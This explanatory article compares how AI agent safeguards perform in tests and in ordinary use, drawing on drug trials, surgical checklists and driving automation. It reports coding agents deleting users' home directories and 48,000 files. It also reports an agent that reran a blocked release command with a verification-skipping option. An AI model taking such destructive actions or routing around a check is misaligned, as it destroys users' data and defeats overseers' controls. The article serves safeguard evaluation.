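# Efficacy and effectiveness of AI agent safeguards: what medicine, driving automation and robotics show

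## What do efficacy and effectiveness mean for a safeguard?

An AI agent carries out tasks by taking actions through software tools, such as running commands, editing files, querying databases and sending messages, sometimes in long sessions that nobody watches. Some of these actions are irreversible, and some go beyond what the user asked for or authorized, which is called overreach. Developers therefore fit agents with safeguards, which are measures meant to stop harmful or irreversible actions, and they test the safeguards and publish the scores. A safeguard can prevent much less harm in ordinary use than in tests. Medicine, driving automation and robotics faced this gap earlier and developed ways to measure or narrow it. The usual terms, efficacy for performance in tests and effectiveness for performance in ordinary use, come from medicine.

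On 10 July 2026, a sub-agent of OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running the model GPT-5.6 Sol, reportedly ran a command to delete a user's home directory, the folder that holds a person's own files. The AI Incident Database, a public register of harms involving AI systems, lists the case. A sub-agent is a helper that the main agent starts for part of a job. The user, Matt Shumer, stopped the process only after it had deleted a material part of his files. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, explained a handful of such reports in a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced. The model tried to redefine $HOME, the variable that holds the address of the home directory, to set up a temporary folder, and then deleted $HOME by mistake. This happened most often when users had turned on full access mode and ran Codex without its sandbox or automated review. OpenAI called the deletions extremely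 rare and said they should not happen even in that mode, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 is deleting user files when given full access*.

OpenAI built the automated review to block this kind of command, as Techzine's *OpenAI explains why GPT-5.6 Sol deletes files* points out. The review was off in the sessions Sottiaux described, so its test scores made no difference there.

### What can stop the command

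A permission prompt lets a person approve or refuse a proposed action before it runs. By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, requests permission before it runs commands or modifies files. The prompt leaves the decision to the person who knows what the task was. It also interrupts that person repeatedly, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve.

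In an automated action check, a model instead of a person reviews each proposed action and allows or blocks it. In one of Anthropic's examples, a user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by matching their names, and issued a command to delete them. Anthropic wants its check to block this because the request was vague, the deletion was irreversible, and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. The check receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed commands, but Anthropic withholds the agent's commentary so that a persuasive justification cannot influence the decision.

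A standing rule decides in advance whether a class of actions is allowed, such as always allowing a code formatter or always blocking deletions outside one folder. Rules are easy to apply and predictable, but they ignore context, and a short request can lead to a larger operation than its wording suggests. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, the safety document that accompanies the model, warns that "clean the folder" can lead to commands that destroy data.

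A sandbox is an isolated software environment in which an agent's actions have no outside effect. In practice, sandboxes usually allow some outside effects deliberately. In the cloud version of Codex, the agent runs in an isolated container with no network access unless someone enables it, according to OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.2-Codex. The defaults that OpenAI listed for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also confine file edits to the current workspace, so a mistaken command to change files in the home directory should fail. Users can loosen these limits and often have to, because plenty of useful work needs network access or files outside the workspace.

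Rollback undoes damage by restoring an earlier state from a backup or version history, so it works only if that backup or history survives. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* (2026) describes an agent that was rebuilding a test environment and mistook pointers to other folders for the folders themselves. The agent followed the pointers into live working files and deleted about 48,000 in under two minutes. It also damaged the project's version history so badly that no one could recover past versions from it. Rollback also can't help with a password that an agent has already sent to a stranger.

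### Ideal conditions and usual ones

The epidemiologist Archie Cochrane defined efficacy and effectiveness for medicine, and *Can it work?* (Haynes, 1999) restates his definitions. Efficacy is the extent to which a treatment does more good than harm under ideal circumstances. Effectiveness is the extent to which it does so under the usual circumstances of care. Lynch's *Evaluating Drug Efficacy and Safety* gives the example of a drug that lowers blood pressure very well in trials but has so many adverse effects that patients stop taking it. The drug's effectiveness is therefore lower than its efficacy.

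Not all medical writers distinguish efficacy from effectiveness, and *The terminology conflict on efficacy and effectiveness in healthcare* attributes some of the disagreement among clinical guidelines to this confusion. Gartlehner, Hansen and Nissman (2006), in *Criteria for Distinguishing Effectiveness From Efficacy Trials in Systematic Reviews*, place efficacy and effectiveness on a continuum from ideal to everyday conditions, with "explanatory" trials toward the ideal end and "pragmatic" trials toward the everyday end.

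Ideal conditions for an agent safeguard are roughly those of a test where the safeguard is on and receives every action in a set of harmful actions assembled by the tester. The test ends once the safeguard returns its decisions. Usual conditions include users who have switched the safeguard off because it kept interrupting them. Efficacy is how well the safeguard stops harmful actions in the test, and effectiveness is how much it reduces the harm that agents do in ordinary use.

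People often confuse efficacy and effectiveness with internal and external validity, which are qualities of a study. A study has internal validity if its result is correct for the cases it examined, and external validity if the result also holds for other cases and settings. A laboratory test can have excellent internal validity and still measure only efficacy. A company that compares incident counts before and after introducing a safeguard is trying to measure effectiveness, but if it also changed the model that month, the comparison has poor internal validity and may give the wrong answer. Gartlehner and colleagues note that increasing one kind of validity tends to reduce the other. Random allocation and blinding remove the influence of patients' and doctors' preferences, which makes a trial's result more trustworthy but its conditions less like everyday care.

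### Four rates

Coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach a safeguard when it is on. Anthropic's automated check, for example, receives shell commands, web requests and changes to files outside the project folder. It does not receive file reads or searches, which cannot change anything, or edits inside the project folder, which users can review through version control. Coverage differs from the share of *all* actions that a safeguard examines. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's automated check and gives an illustrative snapshot in which it reviewed 720 of 10,000 actions, or 7.2%. The check's coverage cannot be calculated from these figures, because it was close to complete if nearly all the dangerous actions were among the 720, but poor if many were among the 9,280 that ran inside the sandbox.

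A safeguard's catch rate is the share of harmful actions reaching it that it stops, and its miss rate is the share that it lets through. Technical papers usually call these recall and the false negative rate. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of harmless actions that the safeguard blocks. Designers can usually lower the miss rate by making a check stricter, but this raises the false alarm rate.

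Even with a low false alarm rate, most of a check's blocks can be mistakes, because harmless actions are much more common than harmful ones. Suppose a check with a 1% false alarm rate and an 80% catch rate examines 10,000 harmless actions and 10 harmful ones. It would block 100 harmless actions and 8 harmful ones, and its users would learn from experience that a block is nearly always wrong.

### From catch rate to harm prevented

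Haynes listed what effectiveness in a community depends on besides efficacy: correct diagnosis, doctors who prescribe and administer the treatment properly, patients who take it, and health services that reach them. Patients typically took less than half of what they were prescribed. A similar list for an agent safeguard can take the form of a product:

*share of harm prevented = coverage × share of sessions with the safeguard on × catch rate × (1 − share of blocked actions that happen anyway)*

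The last factor is included because a blocked action can still happen. In one incident from Anthropic's internal log, a command to release software failed a preliminary check, and the agent ran it again with an option that skips verification. A user can also override a block or run the command by hand. If the agent does something harmless instead, that does not count as the blocked action happening. In the snapshot from Trębacz and colleagues, the check blocked seven actions, and in four of those cases the agent continued by a safer route, as the designers hoped.

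Suppose, with invented numbers, that coverage is 60%, the safeguard is on in 75% of sessions, the catch rate is 83%, and 10% of blocked actions happen anyway. The safeguard would prevent 0.60 × 0.75 × 0.83 × 0.90, or about 34%, of the harm, which is well below its 83% catch rate.

If 1,000 harmful actions go through the chain, 400 are of kinds that the safeguard never examines, and another 150 occur in sessions where it is off. It examines the remaining 450, blocks about 374 and misses about 77. About 37 of the blocked actions happen anyway, so the safeguard prevents about 336 and the other 664 do their damage. A standard test counts only the misses, which make up less than an eighth of those 664.

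The same invented numbers show what perfecting one factor would buy while the others stay put:

| What becomes perfect | Harmful actions prevented, per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 336 |
| Every block holds | 374 |
| Catch rate | 405 |
| Safeguard on in every session | 448 |
| Coverage | 560 |

A team that spent a year improving only the catch rate could not get past 405. The order would change with other inputs, so the table doesn't justify neglecting catch rates in general.

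### What the product leaves out

Multiplying the factors gives an exact result if each is measured among the harmful actions that could still be prevented after the previous step. In practice the numbers are likely to come from different sources, such as a test set for the catch rate and usage logs for the share of sessions, and then the product is right only if the factors are independent. There is good reason to doubt that they are, because people may switch a safeguard off for the same sprawling jobs in which an agent is most likely to do damage. If the quarter of sessions without the safeguard held half of all harmful actions, the second factor would be 0.50 instead of 0.75, and the share prevented would fall from 34% to 22%.

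The catch rate in this multiplication is the rate in use, but a test measures only the rate on its own cases. Because none of the other factors can exceed one, the share prevented cannot be higher than the catch rate in use. It can be higher than the tested catch rate if the test cases were harder than those that come up in practice, so the arithmetic alone does not prove that field results must fall short of test scores.

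The product also treats every harmful action as equally severe. In another made-up example, 95 of 100 harmful actions take an hour each to repair and the other 5 take 200 hours each. A safeguard that stopped all of the small ones and none of the large ones would have a 95% catch rate but prevent only about 9% of the lost time. Ignoring severity can also understate a safeguard's benefit. When Trębacz and colleagues widened one of their tests to include deletions and data tampering, the catch rate dropped. But the check had let most of the missed cases through because it assessed them as not serious enough, and the researchers often agreed with that assessment.

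False alarms can reduce the harm a safeguard prevents by changing how people use it, although the formula has no term for them. Trębacz and colleagues report that people frustrated by constant requests for approval switch to full access, approve commands without understanding them, or write broad standing rules. A sizable minority of users inside OpenAI had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets an agent run almost any program it can write. A stricter check can therefore prevent less harm if it leads more people to turn the safeguard off. If tightening the check in the example raised the catch rate from 0.83 to 0.95 but lowered the share of sessions with the safeguard on from 0.75 to 0.60, the share of harm prevented would fall from 34% to 31%.

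The formula also takes as given the number of harmful actions that agents attempt. A better model can lower this number with no change to the safeguard. OpenAI reports in its September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra that this model is significantly less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to take potentially destructive actions. A safeguard can also raise the number, because users who trust it may give the agent vaguer instructions and broader access, or stop reading what it does. In the example, 66% of the harm still gets through, so if users who felt safer ran tasks that produced 50% more harmful attempts, total harm would return almost exactly to its original level (0.664 × 1.5 ≈ 1.00).

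How much a safeguard prevents also depends on what it replaces. Anthropic says its own automated check is a substantial improvement for people who had been running the agent without permission prompts, but arguably a step backward for those who had been carefully approving every action.

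## Why do treatments and safety measures do less in practice than in trials?

Spironolactone, a diuretic, greatly reduced deaths from severe heart failure in a randomized trial. Doctors in Ontario then prescribed it to many more patients, and hospital admissions for hyperkalemia, its most dangerous side effect, rose sharply with no visible fall in deaths. Hyperkalemia is too much potassium in the blood, which can disturb the heart's rhythm and kill. Spironolactone can cause it by blocking aldosterone, a hormone that makes the kidneys retain salt and excrete potassium. The risk is greater for people who also take an ACE inhibitor, a standard heart failure drug that raises potassium too.

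### A trial and its aftermath

The trial, RALES, enrolled 1,663 patients with severe heart failure, nearly all already on an ACE inhibitor. About half took spironolactone and the rest a placebo, and neither patients nor doctors knew who was taking which. The investigators stopped the trial early, after following patients for an average of 24 months, because the drug was clearly working. By then, 46% of the placebo group and 35% of the spironolactone group had died (Pitt, Zannad and colleagues, 1999, *The effect of spironolactone on morbidity and mortality in patients with severe heart failure*). The drug therefore prevented one death for every nine patients treated. Severe hyperkalemia occurred in 1% of the placebo group and 2% of the spironolactone group, a difference that *Hypotension and Renal Dysfunction* describes as not statistically significant.

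Juurlink, Mamdani and colleagues (2004), in *Rates of hyperkalemia after publication of the Randomized Aldactone Evaluation Study*, linked prescription and hospital records for more than 1.3 million older people in Ontario. Among patients who took an ACE inhibitor and had recently been in hospital for heart failure, the prescription rate for spironolactone rose from 34 per 1,000 in 1994 to 149 per 1,000 by late 2001, with an abrupt increase after the trial was published. Admissions for hyperkalemia rose from 2.4 to 11.0 per 1,000, and associated deaths from 0.3 to 2.0 per 1,000. For 2001 alone, the researchers estimated 560 more admissions and 73 more hospital deaths than expected. Neither deaths from all causes nor readmissions for heart failure fell significantly.

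The rise in hyperkalemia is much stronger evidence than the lack of an observed benefit. If every additional user had gained as much as the trial's patients did, 115 more users per 1,000 patients and an 11-point fall in the risk of death would have meant about 13 fewer deaths per 1,000 over two years. In a group as sick as the trial's placebo patients, 460 per 1,000 would have died without the drug, so deaths would have fallen by less than 3%, which other changes in care could easily have hidden. Hyperkalemia admissions rose by 8.6 per 1,000 from only 2.4, which was much easier to detect. A time series can't prove that the new prescriptions caused those admissions, but both rose abruptly after the trial was published, so a coincidence is unlikely.

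### Different patients

The RALES investigators excluded anyone with a potassium level above 5.0 millimoles per liter. According to *14.1 Heart Failure*, a section of Pfizer's label for the drug, they also excluded people with more than 2.5 milligrams per deciliter of creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly.

Doctors in ordinary practice were less selective. Ko, Juurlink and colleagues (2006), in *Appropriateness of Spironolactone Prescribing in Heart Failure Patients*, found that heart failure patients in Ontario hospitals averaged 75 years old, compared with 65 in the trial. Of the 1,502 who went home with a spironolactone prescription, 18% had raised potassium during their stay. Only 8% had creatinine above the trial's limit, but when the researchers estimated how much blood the kidneys were filtering, about 17% had severe kidney insufficiency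 or kidney failure. The same creatinine reading can mean much weaker kidneys in an older person, so a doctor who applied the trial's limit exactly would still have prescribed the drug to some high-risk patients.

Choosing suitable patients doesn't seem to be enough to reproduce the trial's result. Hernandez, Mi and colleagues (2012) studied 5,887 American patients who were eligible for spironolactone or a similar drug, with an average age of almost 78. Over three years, those who started treatment died about as often as those who did not (49.9% against 51.2%). The treated patients returned to hospital less often for heart failure and more often for hyperkalemia. The study may have missed a survival benefit, because doctors decide whom to treat and may choose the sickest. Another attempt to reproduce RALES, using matched patient records, linked spironolactone to a substantial increase in deaths,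 which *Heart failure medication after a first hospital admission and risk of heart* attributes to the same kind of selection.

### Less monitoring

Patients in the RALES trial had blood tests every four weeks for the first 12 weeks and then every three months, or about six tests in the first year. In *Evidence is what separates doctors from palm readers but there are caveats*, the cardiologist Mandrola also credits research nurses, whom ordinary clinics do not have, with making sure that nothing in a trial is missed.

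*Biochemical monitoring after initiation of aldosterone antagonist therapy in users of renin–angiotensin system blockers* (Sinnott, Mansfield and colleagues, 2017) covers 10,546 people in British primary care who started spironolactone or a similar drug while taking an ACE inhibitor or a related medicine. Only 31% had a blood test within two weeks, and about 1% had six tests within a year. Patients who began with raised potassium were no more likely than others to have the early test, although a starting level of 5.0 to 5.5 more than tripled their odds of hyperkalemia. British heart failure guidelines recommend stopping the drug at a potassium level of 6 or more, but only 68 of the 128 patients whose first test showed such a level stopped within about a month.

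The Ontario pattern did not appear in Tayside, a Scottish region of about 400,000 people where monitoring kept pace with prescribing. Wei, Struthers and colleagues report in *Spironolactone use and renal toxicity* that, among recently hospitalized heart failure patients on ACE inhibitors, spironolactone use rose from 19.8 to 70.1 per 100 between early 1999 and late 2001. The rate of serious hyperkalemia in outpatient tests fell from 9.9 to 6.9 per 100, and hospital admissions for it remained few. The numbers of spironolactone users and potassium tests in the region both doubled, so the average stayed at about five tests per user in each half-year, though some users may have had no tests. The study did not measure whether the drug saved lives, but it shows that spironolactone use can rise sharply without a surge in hyperkalemia.

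*The Effect of Spironolactone Use on Heart Failure Mortality* (Ouzounian, Hassan and colleagues, 2007), a study from Nova Scotia, found no association between the drug and two-year survival among 7,816 heart failure patients. But among the 990 who attended a specialist heart failure clinic, taking spironolactone was associated with about half the odds of dying. Closer supervision is a natural explanation, although patients who get into such a clinic may also be more robust or better at following instructions.

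Eichler and colleagues, quoted in *Relative Effectiveness in Breast Cancer Treatment*, go further and argue that a large gap means "one is not looking at a drug problem but at a healthcare delivery problem". This is mostly right for hyperkalemia but less convincing for the survival benefit, since an 80-year-old with several diseases may gain less from the drug however good the care is.

### Weaker adherence and other treatments

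Patients in trials also take their medicine more reliably. *Choosing between dual and three-drug antiretroviral therapy in aging and comorbid people*, a review of HIV treatment, points out that trials enroll people who are likely to adhere and then support them with frequent visits. Side effects give patients outside trials reasons to stop. In RALES, 10% of the men on spironolactone developed breast growth or pain, compared with 1% on placebo. If half of the patients who would have kept taking the drug in a trial stopped at once in ordinary care and got no benefit, the 11-point reduction in deaths would shrink to 5.5 points.

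Other treatments can add to a drug's risks. In the Ontario hospitals that Ko and colleagues studied, 23% of the patients who went home with spironolactone were also taking potassium supplements. Pulse, a magazine for British doctors, describes a study of older spironolactone users in Ontario that linked the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole to a twelvefold risk of hospital admission for hyperkalemia (high blood potassium).

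A drug can also have a smaller effect when patients take other treatments. Only 15% of patients in RALES, a trial of spironolactone, took a beta-blocker at any time during the trial. Among 82,018 heart failure patients in Quebec, almost 60% did (Lachaine, Beauchemin and Ramos, 2011, *Use, tolerability and compliance of spironolactone in the treatment of heart failure*). If beta-blockers already prevent some of the deaths that spironolactone would have prevented, adding spironolactone saves fewer lives.

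Treatments can also do better in practice than in trials. *Do trial benefits predict real-world gains in metastatic castration resistant prostate cancer* reports stronger associations between new therapies and survival in practice than in trials when patients were compared with those from before each therapy's launch. One possible reason is that doctors had better ways of managing the disease after the launch. The benefit looked smaller when the comparison group was untreated patients from after the launch. Earlier meta-analyses of the gap also disagree with one another, so a shortfall in practice is common but not universal.

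### Diluted delivery and the surgical checklist

A coaching program or a safety routine can change a great deal between a trial and ordinary use, whereas a tablet stays the same. *Tempering implementation optimism* notes that staff in ordinary settings have less time and more uneven training. They may therefore deliver a weaker version. *Banting memorial lecture 2025* gives the example of a diabetes program in which 30% of participants were in remission after a year, compared with 46% in the trial.

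The World Health Organization's surgical safety checklist is the closest medical parallel to an agent safeguard, because it interrupts the work at set points to catch mistakes before they do harm. The surgical team goes through 19 items in three pauses: before anesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient leaves the operating room. Team members confirm the patient's identity and the procedure, introduce themselves by name and role, and check that the patient has received antibiotics if needed.

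Eight pilot hospitals reported very good results with a surgical safety checklist in 2009, and the British health service started a national program within weeks. From July 2010, Ontario's health ministry required hospitals to report publicly how often they used a checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared three months of operations before each hospital adopted a checklist with three months afterward, leaving out the months on either side of the change.

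| | Eight pilot hospitals | 101 Ontario hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 1.5% before, 0.8% after | 0.71% before, 0.65% after |
| Complications | 11.0% before, 7.0% after | 3.86% before, 3.82% after |

Neither change in Ontario was statistically significant. With more than 200,000 operations, the study was large enough to detect an effect close to the pilot's halving of deaths. A small benefit remains possible, since the confidence interval ran from a 20% reduction in the odds of death to a 3% increase. If the fall from 0.71% to 0.65% was not due to chance, it meant about 64 fewer deaths in three months.

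Alex Haynes, who led the pilot, and Atul Gawande defended the checklist in *Is WHO's surgical safety checklist being hyped?* (2019), a debate with David Urbach and Justin Dimick. (This is not the Haynes who restated Cochrane's definitions.) They objected that the Ontario study measured outcomes too soon after hospitals adopted the checklist and included mostly outpatient procedures, such as eye surgery, in which few people die. Both objections are reasonable, but the Ontario data weaken them. Longer and shorter comparison periods gave similar results. Among inpatients, the death rate fell from 1.71% to 1.58%, which was again not statistically significant and was a much smaller fall than the pilot's.

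Low starting rates are harder to rule out as an explanation. Ontario's hospitals had lower rates of death and complications before adopting the checklist than the pilot hospitals had after adopting it, and AHRQ PSNet's *Introduction of surgical safety checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) suggests that checklists may not help once complications are rare enough. Many checklist items were already standard practice in Ontario. *Adoption of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (2014) notes that hospitals there had long been required to mark the surgical site and verify the patient's identity.

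The most serious doubt is whether surgical teams used the checklist properly. Ontario's hospitals reported using it in at least 98% of operations after June 2010, but a member of their own staff, often a nurse in the operating room, decided whether it counted as complete, so the figure does not measure whether anyone stopped and listened. Haynes and Gawande write that England's early mandate produced very high rates of documentation but only patchy meaningful use. At a Dutch hospital that made the checklist mandatory, teams completed it fully in only 39% of operations.

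Counting only the cases with completed checklists makes the checklist look more effective in the Dutch results than it is, because teams tended to skip it in emergencies, when the risk of death is highest. Compared with the period before the checklist was introduced, the odds of death were 77% lower where teams completed it and 57% higher where they skipped it. Skipping it can't explain the increase, since nobody had used the checklist in the earlier period either, so the patients must have differed.

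Outcomes improved when the pilot hospitals adopted the checklist, but a before-and-after comparison of the same hospitals could not show that the checklist was the cause. Staff knew that researchers were watching, which can improve performance by itself, and surgery was becoming safer anyway. Ontario's before-and-after comparison also had no separate control group, but it covered nearly every hospital, not just the enthusiastic ones. It is good evidence that a mandate, as Ontario carried it out, did not quickly produce a large fall in deaths. It doesn't show whether the checklist was ineffective or teams didn't really use it.

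Scotland's program gave hospitals much more support, and deaths after inpatient surgery fell by 39%. Haynes and Gawande point out that there was no such change among patients who did not have operations, which makes a general improvement in hospital care less likely to explain the fall. But the checklist was one part of a wider patient safety program, and the comparison can't separate its effect from that of the other parts. In South Carolina, hospitals that completed a voluntary program of coaching and team training saw a 22% fall in deaths, while other hospitals did not. But hospitals that volunteer for such a program and finish it might have improved without it.

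A randomized trial would address much of this, but by 2019 there had been only one, in two hospitals. It found fewer complications with the checklist but no significant reduction in deaths. Urbach and Dimick criticize it for excluding patients whose teams had not complied. Haynes and Gawande accept that the checklist's effect may be inseparable from the accompanying training, so the dispute is partly about what counts as the safety measure. The successful programs tested a checklist together with coaching and close attention, while the mandate guaranteed little more than a completed form.

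### Alerts that are nearly always wrong

Prescribing software has its own safeguard for spironolactone. While the doctor is writing the prescription, an interruptive alert warns that two drugs interact, and the doctor has to override it before the prescription can go through. Mandrola gets one every time he prescribes spironolactone, so he has to override an alert for every prescription that goes ahead.

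The warning is true but doesn't help much with the decision. Spironolactone added to an ACE inhibitor is the combination that saved lives in RALES. In the study by Hernandez and colleagues, 2.9% of patients who started a drug of this type were readmitted with hyperkalemia within 30 days, compared with 1.2% of those who did not. If an alert had appeared for every new prescription, about 97 in 100 alerts would not have been followed by such a readmission. Of the three readmissions that did follow, one would probably have happened without the drug.

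Doctors who see this pattern for long enough have good reason to stop reading the alerts, just as Claude Code users stop paying attention to permission prompts. These doctors may then miss an alert about trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, for which the warning matters far more.

A more selective alert could appear only when the patient's potassium is already 5.0 or higher. It would have interrupted the doctor for about 13% of the patients whom Sinnott and colleagues followed, and each warning would have signaled a higher risk. It would also have missed the patients who started with normal potassium and developed hyperkalemia later. Expanding the rule to include weak kidneys and potassium supplements would catch some of them but would interrupt doctors more often.

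## Did driving automation perform on the road as tests and simulation predicted?

Driving automation has a mixed record. Antilock brakes shortened stops on test tracks but barely changed the number of fatal crashes, while automatic emergency braking has roughly halved the rear-end crashes it targets. Waymo's driverless taxis have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same areas, and the crashes they avoid are mostly the kinds that simulations suggested they would avoid. Cruise, a rival, published similar safety claims five days before one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street.

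Driver assistance helps a person who remains responsible for driving, while automated driving replaces that person under stated conditions. The industry ranks systems by level, according to *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body funded by insurers. A Level 2 system needs an alert driver at all times, while a Level 4 vehicle such as Waymo's needs no supervision within its operational design domain, the roads, weather and speeds for which its developer intends it. In 2020, Waymo's domain covered roads in part of the Phoenix area with speed limits up to 45 miles per hour, day and night, except in heavy rain or dust storms, according to *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020).

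### Four kinds of driver assistance

Antilock brakes keep the wheels turning during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. They did very well on test tracks, and one forecast based on German crash records was that severe crashes would fall by 10 to 15% if every car had them. When researchers then randomly assigned Munich taxi drivers to cars with and without them, the two groups had different kinds of crashes but about the same number overall. The researchers had expected no lasting benefit because they theorized that drivers accept a certain level of risk and drive less cautiously in safer cars (*Improved safety through improved technical measures*). This response is called behavioral adaptation or risk compensation.

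American crash records showed a similar result. An early evaluation by NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, suggested that drivers with antilock brakes hit other vehicles less often on wet roads. But they also had more single-vehicle crashes, which almost completely offset the benefit, according to Mazzae, Garrott and colleagues in *NHTSA Light Vehicle Antilock Brake System Research Program Task 7.1*. NHTSA's long-run evaluation in 2009 found close to zero net effect on fatal crashes, although the brakes prevented some less serious ones.

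Behavioral adaptation may not be the whole explanation. TRL, a British transport research laboratory, found that accidents increased among older men and women who drove cars with antilock brakes, even when they knew about the system. Among other explanations, TRL suggested one that doesn't involve risk-taking, which is that younger men are physically better able to use the brakes as intended.

Electronic stability control brakes individual wheels when a car starts to skid away from the direction the driver is steering. Researchers compared the same car models before and after stability control became standard equipment, and found that it cut fatal single-vehicle crashes by roughly half. Crashes of this type had become more common with antilock brakes. Stability control needs no action from the driver, who may never notice it, and in American cars it turns back on every time the car is started.

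A lane departure warning beeps or vibrates when the car drifts over a lane marking, but it helps only if the driver has left it on and reacts. When IIHS observers checked cars at dealership service departments, only about half had their lane systems switched on, compared with more than nine in ten for front crash prevention. Even a perfect warning could not have helped the drivers of the other half, just as an agent safeguard does nothing in sessions where the user has turned it off.

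Automatic emergency braking applies the brakes when a collision is imminent. In the original IIHS track test, a car approached a stationary target at 12 and 25 miles per hour, and the best systems stopped the car before it hit the target. The largest field study comes from the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), through which carmakers and NHTSA share data. According to NHTSA's *PARTS*, the study linked records for about 98 million vehicles to 21.1 million police-reported crashes. Cars with emergency braking had 49% fewer front-to-rear crashes than cars without it, and newer models did better than older ones.

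The PARTS researchers also checked their method against actual mileage. Crash studies rarely have mileage for each car, so they usually estimate its exposure from crashes that the system could not have affected. NHTSA reports that the reduction was 50% using actual mileage and 48% using the usual method.

The results for pedestrians are much weaker. PARTS found only a 9% reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. An earlier IIHS study found a larger reduction of about 27% in pedestrian crashes, but no detectable reduction on unlit roads at night. IIHS ran its original pedestrian test in daylight, although about three-quarters of pedestrian deaths in the United States occur in the dark. Poor light seems to matter less when the obstacle is a car, since the PARTS release *Largest Government-Automaker Study Shows Forward Collision Warning and Automatic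 Emergency Braking* reports that the systems performed well against rear-end crashes even in bad lighting and weather.

### Simulated miles and replayed crashes

A simulated mile is one that driving software covers in a computer model of the road. The model generates simulated sensor data, the software steers and brakes in response, and the model calculates what happens next. Some simulations are entirely synthetic, while others start from recordings of real drives. When Waymo announced its first million driverless miles, it also cited "tens of billions of miles" of simulation (*Waymo's First Million Rider-Only Miles*).

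Such totals are hard to interpret because a developer can run one difficult merge ten thousand times with small changes. This helps find faults but is not equivalent to driving the same distance on ordinary streets. Other road users in the simulation also behave as the developer modeled them. *TeraSim* (2025), which presents a rival simulator, argues that scenario-based simulators are poorly suited to estimating real crash rates because they rely on predefined cases. In its own simulated traffic, an open-source driving system had a crash rate about 2,000 times that of human drivers. Nobody can tell whether that estimate was right without a field record for the system.

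Besides mileage totals, Waymo used a set of tests that compared its software with a model of an attentive human driver in dangerous situations caused by another road user (*Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022)). The company wrote in *Waymo's Safety Methodologies and Safety Readiness Determinations* (2020) that neither simulation nor real driving was enough by itself to decide whether a car was ready.

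Schwall and colleagues tested automated cars over 6.1 million miles around Phoenix in 2019, with trained operators who sometimes took over before anything went wrong. For each takeover, the researchers simulated what the software would have done if the operator had not intervened. If the car's simulated path overlapped with another road user's recorded path, they also modeled how that person would have reacted, such as by braking. More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. The rest led to 29 simulated contacts. There were also 18 actual contacts, one of which happened in 2020 during a further 65,000 miles without an operator. Eight of these 47 contacts were severe enough to set off an airbag.

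Waymo also reconstructed 72 fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona, between 2008 and 2017, and simulated its software in place of one driver at a time (Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues, *Waymo simulated driving behavior in reconstructed fatal crashes*). The software avoided all 52 crashes in which it replaced the driver who had started the conflict. When it replaced the driver who had to respond, it avoided 82% of 39 crashes and made another 10% less severe. In the remaining 8%, another vehicle hit the Waymo car from behind.

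The researchers acknowledge that they worked from police reports alone and that the software's real performance might vary. The choice of cases is another weakness. Human crashes often involve speeding or red-light running, which software can avoid simply by following the rules, but they don't include the kinds of crashes that only an automated car would cause. The cases therefore can't show which new errors the software makes.

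### Waymo's record on the road

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury, and 82% fewer in which an airbag deployed. The 95% figure is based on about 3 crashes, compared with the 58 expected for human drivers. An early analysis by Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found an 85% reduction in injury crashes over 7.14 million miles, based on only about 3 such crashes. The reduction in injury crashes has changed little while the mileage has grown 38-fold.

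The human benchmark starts with police-reported crashes and estimates of miles driven in the same counties. Waymo restricts both to passenger vehicles on the kinds of road it uses, leaving out freeways, and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It counts crashed vehicles instead of crashes, because a collision between two human-driven cars is a crash for each of them. These choices matter because crashes per mile are not comparable between fleets that drive in different places and conditions, as *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation (2026)* points out.

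For injury crashes, Waymo also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of these crashes that people never report to the police. Without this correction, the 82% reduction would be about 74%. The correction is sensible, but it uses national data, and underreporting may differ from city to city. Waymo does not correct the benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries in this way.

One objection is that driverless cars are often empty, so fewer people can be hurt in them. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examined crash reports from all operators of automated cars and found that about half of driverless crashes involved an empty car. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 14% of those with an empty car, 44% of those with passengers aboard, and 66% of those in the human comparison group. Empty cars accounted for about 42% of the difference in severity between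 driverless and human crashes. Waymo replies that its cars' airbags deploy even when the car is empty, and that airbag crashes fell about as much as injury crashes. This is good evidence against the claim that empty seats explain most of the improvement, but they probably explain some of it.

The benchmark also includes drunk, tired and distracted drivers, many of them in old cars. This is the right comparison for estimating what Waymo's cars change on today's roads, but it does not show that they drive better than a careful person in a new car. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury insurance claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift (2026)*. The age of the cars therefore explains little of the gap, but the comparison with recent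 models still includes bad drivers.

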